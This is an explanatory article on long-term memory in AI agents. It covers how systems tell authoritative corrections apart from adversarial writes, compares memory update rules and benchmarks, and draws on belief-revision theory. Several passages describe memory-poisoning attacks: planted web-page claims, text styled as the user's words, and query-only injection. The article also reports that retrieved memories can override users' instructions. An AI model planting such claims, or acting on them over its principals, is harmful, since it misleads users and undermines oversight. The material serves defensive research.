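# Authoritative corrections and adversarial writes in AI agent memory

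## How agent memory works, and why a newer claim may be a correction or an attack

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending a message, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. When a session ends, the program discards the context window, the text the model can read at once, and the model itself keeps nothing from the session. Many agents therefore have a memory, a store outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual memory (a user's preferences, a company's policies), experience memory (how past tasks went) and procedural memory (steps for the agent to repeat).

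Stored facts go out of date when people move house or companies rewrite their policies, for example, so a useful memory has to replace old values with new ones. But an agent learns of these changes by reading text, and people who want to mislead it can write that text. An authoritative correction is a newer claim from a source entitled to settle that particular fact, while an adversarial write is a newer claim that someone has planted so that the agent will later believe or do what they want.

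A coding assistant might, for example, have the entry "the project uses PostgreSQL" in its memory, then read some weeks later that the project has moved to MongoDB, a different database system. The project's maintainer may have typed this into the chat, or the assistant may have read it on a web page that an attacker controls, which it opened while looking up an unrelated error message. The assistant will write code for the wrong database if it ignores the maintainer or believes the attacker.

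A correction and an attack can have identical wording. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make this point about commands in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. A request to delete a file is routine clean-up in one setting and an attack in another, depending on who issued it and why. They define the context of an action as the user's prompt, the steps taken so far, the memory, the state of outside systems, the currently authenticated sources, and a graph of which sources may access or influence which others. They treat security as a relation between an action and that whole context. Likewise, replacing "PostgreSQL" with "MongoDB" in a memory store can be a correction or an attack, depending on the context.

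### The path of a fact

In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) divide the life of a memory entry into six phases. Two of them concern sharing between agents and deletion. The other four trace the path of a single fact from the agent's input to its behaviour:

1. **Write.** The agent turns something it has read into an entry. From a long chat with the maintainer it might extract the single line "the project uses PostgreSQL".
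2. **Storage.** The memory system indexes the entry, and may compress it, merge it with others or eventually drop it.
3. **Retrieval.** When a new request comes in, the system selects a few entries that seem to bear on it, by similarity of meaning, by keywords or by links in a graph, and places them in the context window.
4. **Use.** The model answers, plans or calls a tool with those entries in view. Asked for a backup script, the assistant now writes one for PostgreSQL without asking which database the project runs.

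*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, condenses the path into two equations. Let $M_t$ be the state of the memory after session $t$, starting from an empty store. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the full record of session $t$, and $U$ is the extraction, linking or merging that the memory system performs when the session ends. The second equation describes the start of a session, when the retrieval method $\rho$ uses the user's prompt $x_t$ to select entries $c_t$ from the state left by the previous session. A claim that the agent reads in one session can therefore influence it through memory only in later sessions. Because $\tau_t$ includes tool results as well as the user's words, an attacker who controls a single tool result controls part of the input to $U$ without altering the memory software.

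Text can reach the write step through channels such as user messages, tool output, web pages, documents (including emails) and other agents. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, injects false material through user input, tool returns and messages between agents. Writes also differ in what triggers them. In what Dash and colleagues call a direct write, an explicit instruction to remember something leads the agent to store exactly what the instruction contains. In an inferred write, the model itself selects what to keep. It may be following a standing rule in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant, or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. It may also be consolidating, which means summarising or merging material into memory entries, for instance because the context window is full.

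An explicit instruction to save something can come from a source other than the user. A language model reads all its input as one sequence of tokens, so it can mistake a memory command on a web page for a request from the user. The attacker's page about MongoDB needs no command, because a plain statement about the project looks relevant, and a rule to save relevant facts applies to it. Dash and colleagues add that agent systems typically don't validate what the model decides to save before storing it.

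### Five reasons for a conflict

Suppose the MongoDB claim reaches the write step and the memory system notices that it contradicts the stored entry. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu et al., 2026), a survey of memories that store facts as nodes and links, divides such conflicts into three kinds. In temporal supersession, a newer state replaces an earlier one. In user correction, the stored fact was wrong. In contextual coexistence, both values are valid in different contexts. The survey warns against applying one rule to all three, in which the newest claim wins.

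All three kinds apply only if the newer claim is true. It could also be false, either because the speaker is mistaken or because an attacker planted it.

| Why the claims conflict | In the example | What the memory should then hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world changed | The team migrated last week | MongoDB as the current value, PostgreSQL as history |
| The old entry was wrong | The assistant had misread a configuration file | MongoDB as the current value, the old entry marked as an error |
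| Both hold in different contexts | The main application runs on PostgreSQL, the analytics service on MongoDB | Both values, each with its scope |
| The speaker is mistaken | The maintainer has confused this project with another | PostgreSQL as the current value |
| The claim is planted | The sentence comes from the attacker's page | PostgreSQL as the current value, with at most a note of what the page contained |

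Last-write-wins, the rule that the newest claim about a fact always becomes the current value, gives the right answer when the world has changed or when the old entry was wrong. It fails in the other three cases. The two cases it handles also require treating the old entry differently. "PostgreSQL" is still the correct answer to a question about last spring if the database has since been migrated, but not if the entry was wrong from the start. In that case, whatever the assistant concluded from the entry also needs to be rechecked.

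A correction can come through a legitimate channel and in good faith but still be wrong, because the speaker is mistaken. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models on corrections that pointed to an error where there was none. When the memory had kept the source figures for a total, a Llama model and a Grok model each rechecked the item the user had named, found it correct, and returned the true total in all 24 trials. When the false corrections were more insistent, the result depended on the model's capability, and weaker models followed a confident human over their own working. When the memory had kept only a lossy summary, the model had nothing to recompute from. Retained evidence therefore helps when a model can recalculate the fact, which it can't do for a fact such as which database a team has chosen.

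A memory system can also keep a claim without accepting it as fact. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with one compartment for accepted facts, one for pending claims, and one for superseded and rejected records, which keep distinct labels. In the paper's example, a woman named Mia changes jobs, and her former position moves into the history. Then an unconfirmed report of a promotion arrives. The memory should leave her current position as it is and hold the promotion as pending. Rejecting the promotion would leave the same accepted facts, so a question about Mia's job would get the same answer today either way, but only a deferred claim stays open to later evidence. The assistant could treat the MongoDB sentence in the same way, though it would still need to know whose word counts as confirmation.

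### Who may settle which fact

A source's authority depends on the fact in question. A customer can settle their own address by stating it, but only the shop's management can settle its refund policy. A single ranking of sources by trust cannot represent this, because the customer should rank above management on the address and below it on the refund policy.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, call the relation "standing". They studied it in software package registries rather than memory stores, but the structure carries over. A coding agent has to choose between two packages, each with a description by its own publisher. One publisher adds a false sentence about the rival package, for example that its development has stopped. In a test on 72 such pairs the undefended agent fell for the false claim every time, and a valid digital signature on the attacker's package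 brought that down only to 69. The signature proves who published the package and has no bearing on what that publisher may assert about someone else's. (The attack's success ranged from none to all across eight model versions, so the figure of 72 does not describe agents in general.)

Standing is useful because a system can check it without finding out what is true. Whether development of a package has stopped depends on its maintainers' intentions, which no registry records, but a system can look up whether the speaker owns the package. Similarly, in the database example, a system can tell that the owner of a website about error messages is not the project's maintainer without knowing what the project runs on. This check requires a record of who has the authority to settle which questions. Registries have such a record for packages, but Dash and colleagues find that current agent systems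 have no robust mechanism even for tracking where a stored entry came from.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to memory itself. It holds that authority over a principal, meaning a person the agent serves, originates only in that principal's own assertions, instructions and authorisations. When several principals share a memory, each one's words carry authority only over that person. A web page is a good source for what the page contained, but not for what the user's team decided. So the entry "a web page claimed that the project had moved to MongoDB" would be accurate even if the attacker wrote the page. The harm comes when the agent shortens this to "the project has moved to MongoDB". Louck and colleagues point out that formal languages for access rules have long distinguished between what someone said and what is true. In one of these languages, a party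 that hears a statement learns only that the speaker made it.

An entitled source can still be wrong, and a source without that standing can be right. The maintainer may announce a migration that failed overnight, and an unknown blogger may describe the project's database correctly. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) makes the same distinction about trust levels, which some memory systems assign to a claim based on the channel it arrived on. An untrusted memory may be accurate, and an internal one may be wrong. A system can assign these levels because it doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. Karunanidhi argues that, for the same reason, a defence built on them cannot be complete.

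Whether an authoritative statement can be false depends on the kind of statement. Li and colleagues borrow from the philosopher John Searle's classification of speech acts and treat a permission as a declaration, which takes effect by being issued. If the maintainer tells the assistant that it may delete old backups, then it may, and the maintainer cannot be mistaken about that. But "We have moved to MongoDB" is a factual claim about the servers, and checking them could show that the maintainer is wrong. Authority over this kind of fact therefore determines whose claim the memory should adopt for now, and the claim can still be checked later.

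### What the attacker can do

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024), one of the early studies of these attacks, planted malicious records in agents' memories and knowledge bases. Its average attack success rate (the share of attacks that produce the result the attacker wanted) was at least 80%, with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, March 2025) presented MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user with no direct access to the store adds harmful records to it just by sending the agent queries.

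Later work mostly assumes that the attacker can do little more than get text into a channel the agent reads. Karunanidhi argues that this requires no special access, since it is possible with any agent that browses the web or calls a tool with outside data. His attacker can guess which questions the agent will face and phrase a false statement to match them, but cannot edit or delete stored entries, read the victim's private memories, change how the system ranks results, or raise a claim's trust level. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot write directly to the store or forge the record of which channel an input came through. Their attacker can still write anything within a document, including sentences styled as the user's own words, claims of prior approval, or paraphrases of one message across many pages.

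Threat models differ on whether users can be attackers. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can act as users and memories that several users share, which puts MINJA outside their scope, whereas Li and colleagues include attacks between principals who share a memory. The narrower model may be enough for an assistant with a single owner, but a company-wide assistant needs the wider one, because a colleague's message is a legitimate input and may still concern a fact that the colleague has no right to settle. The assumption that an attacker cannot raise a trust level can also fail, since an agent's own summaries can omit where a claim came from.

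According to Dash and colleagues, an attack succeeds only if the text causes a write, the resulting entry has the content the attacker wants, and a later request retrieves that entry. Li and colleagues add that a later answer or action must rely on the claim as if someone entitled to make it had done so. If the assistant merely stores or reports what the page contained, the attack has failed.

Persistence makes this worse than an attack confined to one session. In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, but those instructions work only while they are in the context window and disappear when the session ends. An attack on memory needs only one successful write. The assistant may read the attacker's page on a Monday and write the faulty script three weeks later, when nothing in the new request is suspicious. In the meantime, it may have derived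 further entries from the false one or passed it to other agents through a shared store. Lin and colleagues observe that a detector that examines single turns cannot link the original write to its later effect. They also cite experiments in which a sufficiently salient retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions.

Once the false value "MongoDB" is stored, the maintainer's statement that the project still runs on PostgreSQL becomes a newer claim that conflicts with memory, so a filter that blocks changes to established facts will block the correction too.

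## Rules for replacing a stored fact

When a new claim contradicts a stored entry, a memory system has to decide which value is current and what to do with the other one. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) classifies existing designs by how they handle these two decisions. Some systems choose the current value as soon as the claim arrives, while others wait until a question depends on it. Some erase the rejected value and others keep it. The classification does not consider who made the claim, and most of the rules give this little weight.

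The test case for each rule is the coding assistant that stored PostgreSQL as the project's database and now reads that the project has moved to MongoDB.

### Overwriting

In Mem0, a memory system published in 2025, a language model decides what to do with each new fact when it is extracted. It can add the fact as a new entry (ADD), update an existing entry (UPDATE) or delete one (DELETE). If the store lists PostgreSQL as the database and the new fact is that the database is now MongoDB, UPDATE overwrites the PostgreSQL entry with MongoDB, while DELETE removes the PostgreSQL entry. If the model picks ADD by mistake, the store keeps both entries and contradicts itself.

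A successful UPDATE leaves a single entry that takes few tokens to read. But it overwrites the old value, so the assistant can no longer tell which database the project ran on last spring, and if the new claim was false, the store has no copy of the true value to restore. The model chooses the operation based on how it interprets the new statement against the old one, so a planted sentence can trigger an UPDATE just by looking like ordinary project news.

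The model can also fail to update at all. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, 140 household objects each had a recorded location, and a report then said that the object had moved. Mem0 adopted the report in only 8.6% of cases. The reports in this test were false, so the low figure may look like resistance to bad information. But nothing distinguished them from true reports when they arrived, and Mem0 would presumably have missed genuine moves about as often. (It ran on a small model with four billion parameters, and its designers built it for conversation rather than for streams of such reports.)

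### Keeping everything and choosing at retrieval

The opposite approach is to append every statement and let the model resolve conflicts when it answers a question. Nothing is lost, but a search by similarity of meaning may return the older sentence and miss the newer one. Qin and Lu describe a runner whose best five-kilometre time improves from 27:12 to 25:50. The runner stated the old time plainly, in words close to those of the later question, and mentioned the new time only in passing, so the search tends to return the old one.

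Retrieving both sentences isn't always enough either. In another experiment, Qin and Lu moved an object one, two, four or eight times and mixed in reports about four other objects. The agent retrieved ten reports by similarity and had to say where the object was now. It was right every time after one move, but only 25% of the time after eight. The relevant reports were nearly always among the ten. When they gave the model just those reports, in order of arrival, it answered correctly in 94.3% of the eight-move cases, so it had mostly struggled to work out the order. A version that updated a single current value as each report arrived was right every time, however often the object moved.

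Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, give the approach more structure. Their system, RD-Forget, keeps every observation in an archive and builds a fresh selection from it for each question. A language model that they call the curator reads the archive with the question in view, extracts the relevant facts, and assigns each to a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope. An older fact $m_o$ counts as superseded by a newer fact $m_n$ only if

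$$\text{slot}(m_o) = \text{slot}(m_n), \qquad \text{status}(m_n) = \text{ACTIVE}.$$

The curator would treat PostgreSQL as superseded and leave it out of the selection when asked which database the project uses, but could bring it back when asked about last spring. The scope also puts the main application's database and the analytics service's database in different slots, so neither replaces the other. Suppressing old values matters even for a strong model. When Li and Li left them in the selection, GPT-5.6-Luna's accuracy on questions about updated facts fell from 93.59% to 60.26%.

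RD-Forget also accepts a planted sentence, because it answers questions about the present from the latest explicit update in the history, which here is the attacker's. The archive keeps the maintainer's original statement, so if someone later discovers that the page was hostile, the system can leave the page out of its next selection. Until then, the curator can repeat the mistake with every question. It also has to consult the history each time, which takes more work than reading one stored value.

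### Validity dates

Zep and its graph engine, Graphiti, store facts as links between nodes and record the interval during which each link holds. They are bitemporal, meaning they track both when a fact was true in the world and when the system recorded it. When a newer fact contradicts an older one, the system ends the older fact's interval but keeps the fact. If the project switched from PostgreSQL to MongoDB last week, the PostgreSQL fact would be valid until then and the MongoDB fact from then on, so the assistant could answer questions about either period. In principle, the two timelines also handle facts reported late. If the maintainer mentions in June that the migration took place in April, the PostgreSQL interval can end in April.

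According to Qin and Lu, these systems settle conflicts by timestamp, so the last write still wins, though the systems keep earlier facts as history. The attacker's sentence ends the validity interval of the PostgreSQL fact just as the maintainer's would. If the system takes the date of the change from the text, the attacker also controls the date. The history is then wrong too, because it includes a migration that never took place.

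Relying on timestamps also forces a system to choose between conflicting reports when the evidence favors neither. Qin and Lu gave several systems two reports that placed the same object in different locations, without indicating which was later or more reliable. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases, and half the time its answers matched the truth that emerged later, which is no better than chance. These rates may not hold with a larger model. Graphiti ran on the same small model as the other systems, and a larger one greatly improved its extraction of facts in a different test.

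### Typed links between versions

Memory of Memory (MoM), Qin and Lu's own design, stores each fact as a chain of versions with the current value at the head. When a new statement arrives, a language model compares it with the head and selects one of six operations. If a new value replaces the old one, MoM keeps the old value and records how the new value relates to it.

| Operation | A statement that would call for it | Current value afterwards | Status of the other value |
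| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACCEPT | "We migrated to MongoDB last week" | MongoDB | PostgreSQL: superseded |
| REJECT | "It was never PostgreSQL, it's MongoDB" | MongoDB | PostgreSQL: contradicted |
| CONTEST | An undated note that names MongoDB | PostgreSQL, with a flag | MongoDB: alternative |
| RESOLVE | A later check that finds MongoDB on the servers | MongoDB | PostgreSQL: contradicted |
| REVOKE | "The news of the migration was a mistake" | PostgreSQL again | MongoDB: revoked |
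| NOOP | "PostgreSQL is working well for us" | PostgreSQL, with added support | None |

ACCEPT and REJECT distinguish a change in the world from an error in the old entry. REVOKE depends on the link between versions. Someone who withdraws the news about MongoDB may not mention PostgreSQL, so the system finds the earlier value by following the link from MongoDB to what it replaced. A list of old values without links wouldn't show which one to restore. Graphiti keeps the earlier value, but Qin and Lu found that it has no operation for reopening a closed interval.

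CONTEST lets the memory record a conflict without resolving it. In the test with two conflicting reports, MoM recorded both and flagged the conflict in all 140 cases. After a further report resolved the conflict, MoM gave the right answer 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept the raw statements and left the model to reconcile them.

MoM records the source of every observation but doesn't use it to choose an operation. Qin and Lu evaluate last-write-wins in order of arrival and leave conflicting source authority to future work, although they think the operations could express it. They list as a limitation that an untrusted observation can supersede a trusted value, which they call memory poisoning.

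So the attacker's sentence about MongoDB would most likely lead to an ACCEPT. Qin and Lu's test of withdrawn reports suggests how readily this happens. They gave their own agent a false report worded like a true one, and before the report was withdrawn, the agent gave the false location in at least 97.9% of cases under every memory setup. The repair operations have the same weakness. After a real migration, a planted remark that the news had been a mistake could lead to a REVOKE and restore PostgreSQL as the stored fact.

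CONTEST would limit the damage because PostgreSQL would remain the current value. But the model is supposed to choose CONTEST only when the statements give no sign of which takes precedence, and "has moved to" is such a sign. If the model contested every change, the maintainer's correction would also have to wait.

These rules work only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same fact. MoM's model invents a label, or key, for each fact as it reads, so the same attribute can get several keys. It produced 346 keys for a stream with 239 distinct attributes. Qin and Lu therefore compare each new key with the existing ones by similarity and ask a model whether the closest match means the same thing, which reduced the number to 307. The problem is harder in natural conversation, where 20,141 facts ended up under 18,050 separate keys even with a larger model extracting them.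 Most new values were therefore not matched with the old ones they should have replaced. The maintainer's correction can fail this way even if no rule rejects it, because the memory stores "main datastore: MongoDB" and "project database: PostgreSQL" as separate facts and treats both as current.

### Gates on the write

The rules so far determine what happens to the old value once the system accepts a new one. Other designs add a test that a new claim must pass before the system accepts it.

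Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexLedger*, built such a gate for voice assistants that listen while they speak. An assistant of this kind hears half-finished sentences and remarks meant for other people in the room, most of which should leave its memory unchanged. Their system, ACT-Mem, gives each event $t$ a score

$$g_t = p_t^{\text{addr}} \; p_t^{\text{complete}} \; \big[\,p_t(\text{WRITE}) + p_t(\text{UPDATE})\,\big] \; c_t .$$

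The first factor is the estimated probability that the speaker was addressing the assistant, and the second is the probability that the utterance was complete. The bracket adds the probabilities that the utterance introduces a fact or revises one, and $c_t$ is the confidence of the small network that makes these estimates. A candidate $m_j$ may then supersede an active entry $m_i$ only if

$$k_j = k_i, \qquad t_j > t_i, \qquad \hat{o}_j = \text{UPDATE}, \qquad g_j \geq \tau_{\text{write}} .$$

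A candidate can replace a stored fact only if it has the same key, it is newer, the network has classified it as an update, and its score reaches the write threshold, so being newer is no longer enough. Li, Guan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.35.

Suppose the maintainer tells the assistant about MongoDB and the factors are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The score is about 0.73, and the update goes through. If the maintainer says the same thing to a colleague, the first factor might drop to 0.1 and the score to about 0.08. No factor can exceed 1, so a single factor below 0.35 blocks the write.

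The gate filters out irrelevant speech. When the researchers removed the check on who was being addressed, the rate at which the assistant adopted irrelevant remarks rose from 11.42% to 17.35%. But in 40 calibration sessions, the gate admitted only 55.26% of what it should have. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowered this share to 48.95% and couldn't reduce wrong admissions, because there were already none.

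An attacker's claim can meet all four conditions. The formula accounts for whom the speaker was addressing, but it has no term for whether the speaker has the authority to decide the fact. Anyone who tells the assistant in a complete sentence that the project has moved to MongoDB gets the same score as the maintainer would. The perfect record in the calibration sessions doesn't show that the formula resists such claims, because the dialogues were synthetic and their distractors were asides and irrelevant details, not lies told to the assistant.

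*MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to decide whether a newer entry replaces an older one. Its optional SUPERSEDE operator runs during periodic maintenance, so both entries remain active until then. The operator first finds pairs of entries that are very similar in meaning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.85) and that a simple word-based detector flags as contradictory. The judge then assesses each pair under three different prompts. One tests whether the newer statement directly replaces the older, one tests whether it comes later in time, and one challenges the judge to find a way both could be true. The newer entry wins if at least 60% of the verdicts favour it, which means two of the three. The system retires the older entry but keeps its links, so it can restore the entry if the two statements turn out to be compatible.

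These questions help distinguish a replacement from two facts that hold in different contexts, but they don't detect a planted replacement. "The project has moved to MongoDB" replaces the PostgreSQL entry, comes later and conflicts with it, whoever wrote it. The filters before the judge may even give the attacker an advantage. A maintainer's short remark, such as "it's Mongo now", may fall below the 0.85 similarity threshold, while an attacker can word a claim to resemble the entry it is meant to displace.

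A successful replacement also raises the new entry's priority in later searches. MEMOIR gives each memory an importance value that grows as the memory proves useful for answers, and the winner of a SUPERSEDE receives at least half the loser's value:

$$w(m_n) \leftarrow \max\big(w(m_n),\; 0.5\, w(m_o)\big).$$

If the PostgreSQL entry had reached 0.8 through months of use, the planted MongoDB entry would start at 0.4 or more. This is sensible for genuine updates, since a topic that mattered before will probably matter again, but it also means a false entry can start higher because the true one was used often. It is still unclear how often the operator makes the right decision. Anand and colleagues report that it prevented 82.9% of stale retrievals in a supplementary test, but say they have not yet evaluated it at realistic scale.

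One gate, described in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), does take the source into account. It scores each incoming item with a weighted sum of the source's reputation, the item's novelty and the source's reliability, giving reputation the most weight. Items above a threshold enter the active store, and the rest go to an archive from which the system can later promote them. When an admitted item updates an older one, the older one also moves to the archive, with links between the two in both directions.

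In Zahn and Chana's main experiment, the gate raised a model's accuracy from 13.3% to 100% on 10 correct facts and 40 misleading ones. But all the correct facts came from high-reputation sources and all the misleading ones from low-reputation sources, so the experiment shows that the gate works when a source's reputation matches its accuracy. That might not be true in the database example, because they judge reliability by signs such as peer review, institutional backing and independent corroboration, and a chat message from the maintainer has none of these. A planted comment on a respected site could also receive the site's score.

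The novelty score also works against corrections. It measures how little an item resembles anything in the active store, and a correction typically repeats the stored statement with one word changed. "The project uses MongoDB" would therefore score low on novelty because the store already holds a nearly identical statement. A heavy weight on reputation can compensate, but only if the gate treats the maintainer as a reputable source.

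### How ChatGPT updates its memory

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and mostly in response to a clear cue, such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI says these entries tended to become outdated and eventually wrong or irrelevant. In April 2025, the company added a background process it calls "dreaming", which curates memories from past chats without a user's request.

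The Decoder reports that the 2026 version now writes a continuous profile of the user, divided into areas such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of keeping a list of separate facts. It updates this profile in the background. When a user returns from a trip, for instance, ChatGPT is supposed to stop recommending places at the destination. A rule triggered by contradictions would miss this kind of change, because the old entry goes out of date as time passes and the user may never say that the trip is over.

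Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's internal evaluations, a measure called accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. Neither figure shows how often ChatGPT would adopt a planted claim, and a system can get better at updating facts that have changed while also becoming more likely to accept false updates.

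According to OpenAI's help page, users can tell ChatGPT that something it remembers is wrong or outdated, and can correct or delete saved memories. ChatGPT may also show which past chat, file, saved memory or connected email contributed to an answer, though the list may be incomplete. Giving the account holder the final decision makes sense for facts about their own life, but it relies on them noticing the error, and connected email contains text that other people wrote.

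### Belief revision and the success postulate

Philosophers and logicians studied how to replace beliefs long before agents had memories. The standard theory goes back to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and it goes by their initials, AGM. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $K$ that contains everything that follows logically from it. Revising $K$ by a new sentence $\alpha$ gives a new set $K * \alpha$, which has to satisfy a list of postulates. Two of them are central in the account that Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give of the theory:

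$$\text{Success: } \alpha \in K * \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{Consistency: if } \alpha \text{ is consistent, so is } K * \alpha .$$

Suppose the assistant believes $p$, that the project uses PostgreSQL, and $r$, that it uses only one database. Together these imply that the project doesn't use MongoDB. The assistant then revises its beliefs by $m$, that the project uses MongoDB. By Success, the new set contains $m$, so by Consistency it can't contain both $p$ and $r$. The assistant must give up $p$, which fits a migration to MongoDB, or $r$, which fits a project that uses the two databases in different parts.

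AGM settles this choice with an ordering of possible worlds by plausibility. If $[\![\alpha]\!]$ stands for the worlds in which $\alpha$ is true, then the new beliefs are those that hold in the most plausible of these worlds:

$$[\![K * \alpha]\!] = \text{opt}\big([\![\alpha]\!], \preceq_K\big).$$

AGM revision considers only worlds in which the new claim $\alpha$ is true, however plausible the others may be. AGM therefore describes what else to change once an agent has accepted a claim. Last-write-wins also assumes that the new claim should be accepted, but it applies to a single stored value.

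Non-prioritised revision drops the Success postulate, so that an agent can turn a claim away. One version is the credibility-limited revision of Sven Ove Hansson and co-authors, which adds a set $C$ of credible sentences:

$$K \circ \alpha = \begin{cases} K * \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \in C, \\ K & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Write gates, such as ACT-Mem's threshold, determine which utterances may change the memory. An utterance below that threshold leaves the stored facts unchanged.

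Booth and Varzinczak want to allow for claims that an agent rejects at first and accepts after an explanation. Most people would doubt that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles, but they would doubt it less after learning that the king had visited a local school that day. Booth and Varzinczak therefore drop a condition in the original version of credibility-limited revision, which says that whatever follows from a credible sentence is itself credible. Under that condition, if the lunch and the school visit were credible together, the lunch would have to be credible alone.

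Their version is closer to how people handle surprising news. It would help a maintainer who announces an unexpected migration and then gives the reason, but it would also help an attacker, whose page can give a reason too.

A credible set has a more basic limit as a defense against planted claims, because the result $K \circ \alpha$ depends only on the existing beliefs and the new sentence. If the maintainer and the attacker each present the sentence $m$ to an assistant with the same beliefs, the assistant must accept it from both or reject it from both. This holds for any $C$ that contains only sentences. To treat the two differently, the rule needs a set of pairs $(s, \alpha)$, where $s$ is a source and $\alpha$ is a claim on which that source has standing.

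Someone then has to fill that set. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field by Almeida and Casals (2026), describes a similar gap in the original theory, which requires an ordering of preferences but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts.

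## What benchmarks of changing facts reward

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with official answers, to test how well a memory system replaces old facts. In a typical update question, the history gives one value for a fact and then a different value. The agent has to give the current value, and the official answer is the later one. An agent that always believes the latest claim will therefore be right, as long as it can find that claim.

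### How update questions work

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and co-authors presented in 2025, is a benchmark of long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Of its 500 questions, 78 test knowledge updates, in which a fact from one session changes in a later one. One asks where Rachel moved to, and the official answer is "the suburbs". Another asks how many Korean restaurants the user has tried, and the answer is four. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) describes two versions of the histories. The short one has only the sessions that contain the evidence, about two per question, and the long one has about 48 sessions and 122,000 tokens. A language model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official one.

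MemoryAgentBench, by Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley, tests updates with FactConsolidation, a dataset of numbered lists of short statements, such as "The capital of India is New Delhi", in which later statements contradict earlier ones. The prompt states that "the newer fact has larger serial number" and tells the model to resolve conflicts by finding the newest fact. The lists follow this rule, so the higher-numbered statement in each contradictory pair contains the answer.

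A single-hop question can be answered from one statement, while a multi-hop question needs a chain of them, for example from an athlete to their sport, then to the sport's country of origin, then to that country's capital. An answer counts as correct if it contains the official answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

Many of the newer statements are false in the real world. They trace back to MQuAKE, a 2023 dataset for testing whether researchers can edit the facts a language model has learned. In one question, the official occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization is "basketball player". Invented facts are useful because a model can't answer from what it learned in training. But an agent gets the point only if it adopts the later statement, however implausible.

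### How far the newest-claim rule gets

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, measured how much of FactConsolidation the rule in the prompt can solve by itself. They wrote a program, which they call a resolver, that uses no language model and learns nothing. It matches each statement to one of 35 fixed sentence patterns and turns it into a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a value $o$. For each subject and relation, it keeps only the value from the statement with the highest number:

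$$v(s, r) = o_k, \qquad k = \max\{\, i : (s_i, r_i) = (s, r) \,\}.$$

To answer a question, the resolver finds names in it that also appear in the remaining facts. It follows chains of up to six facts from those names and uses a fixed table of scores to pick the chain whose relations best match the question's wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp developed the program on the shortest of the four lists and then ran it unchanged on the other three.

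The resolver correctly answered 642 of the 800 questions (80.25%), including 447 of the 600 (74.5%) about the three lists not used to develop it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that had each full list in its context window, scored 75.0% overall and 68.5% on those three lists. The researchers also built an agent that searched each list by keyword and gave the ten best passages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent scored 35.6%.

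| Statements in the list | Resolver, single-hop / multi-hop | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Keyword-search agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 455 | 100% / 95% | 99% / 90% | 70% / 19% |
| 2,310 | 95% / 62% | 98% / 70% | 65% / 7% |
| 4,580 | 93% / 73% | 98% / 71% | 60% / 4% |
| 18,332 | 88% / 36% | 65% / 9% | 56% / 4% |

Gemini did better than the resolver on the two middle lists. The resolver leads overall because of the longest list, where it got 124 of 200 questions right and Gemini got 74. Published scores for memory systems on that list are lower still. Mem0 got 18% of the single-hop questions right and 2% of the multi-hop ones, and Zep got 7% and 3%. Those systems read the list in small pieces and used different prompts, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

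To check that the questions depend on recency, Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed the resolver to keep the first value for each fact instead of the last. It then failed 526 of the 642 questions it had previously answered correctly and answered seven new ones correctly, for a total of 123 out of 800, or about 15%.

For 67 of the questions that the original resolver missed, following the benchmark's rule correctly gives a different answer from the official one. One question asks for the capital of the country that gave rise to the sport Rogério Ceni plays. The chain leads to India. Statement 158 gives India's capital as New Delhi, and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto, a city in Italy. Under the rule the answer is Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. A later statement had replaced the official answer in 50 of the 67 cases, including this one, and an intermediate step in the other 17.

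Gemini was marked correct on 84.7% of the questions that the resolver solved, but on only 10.4% of these 67. On 17 of the 67, its answer contained the value that the rule produces, so it apparently lost the point for following the prompt. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because most of the 67 are multi-hop questions on long lists, which are difficult anyway. Among multi-hop questions on the longest list, Gemini was marked correct on 4 of the 36 that the resolver solved and 1 of the 34 whose official answer the rule can't produce.

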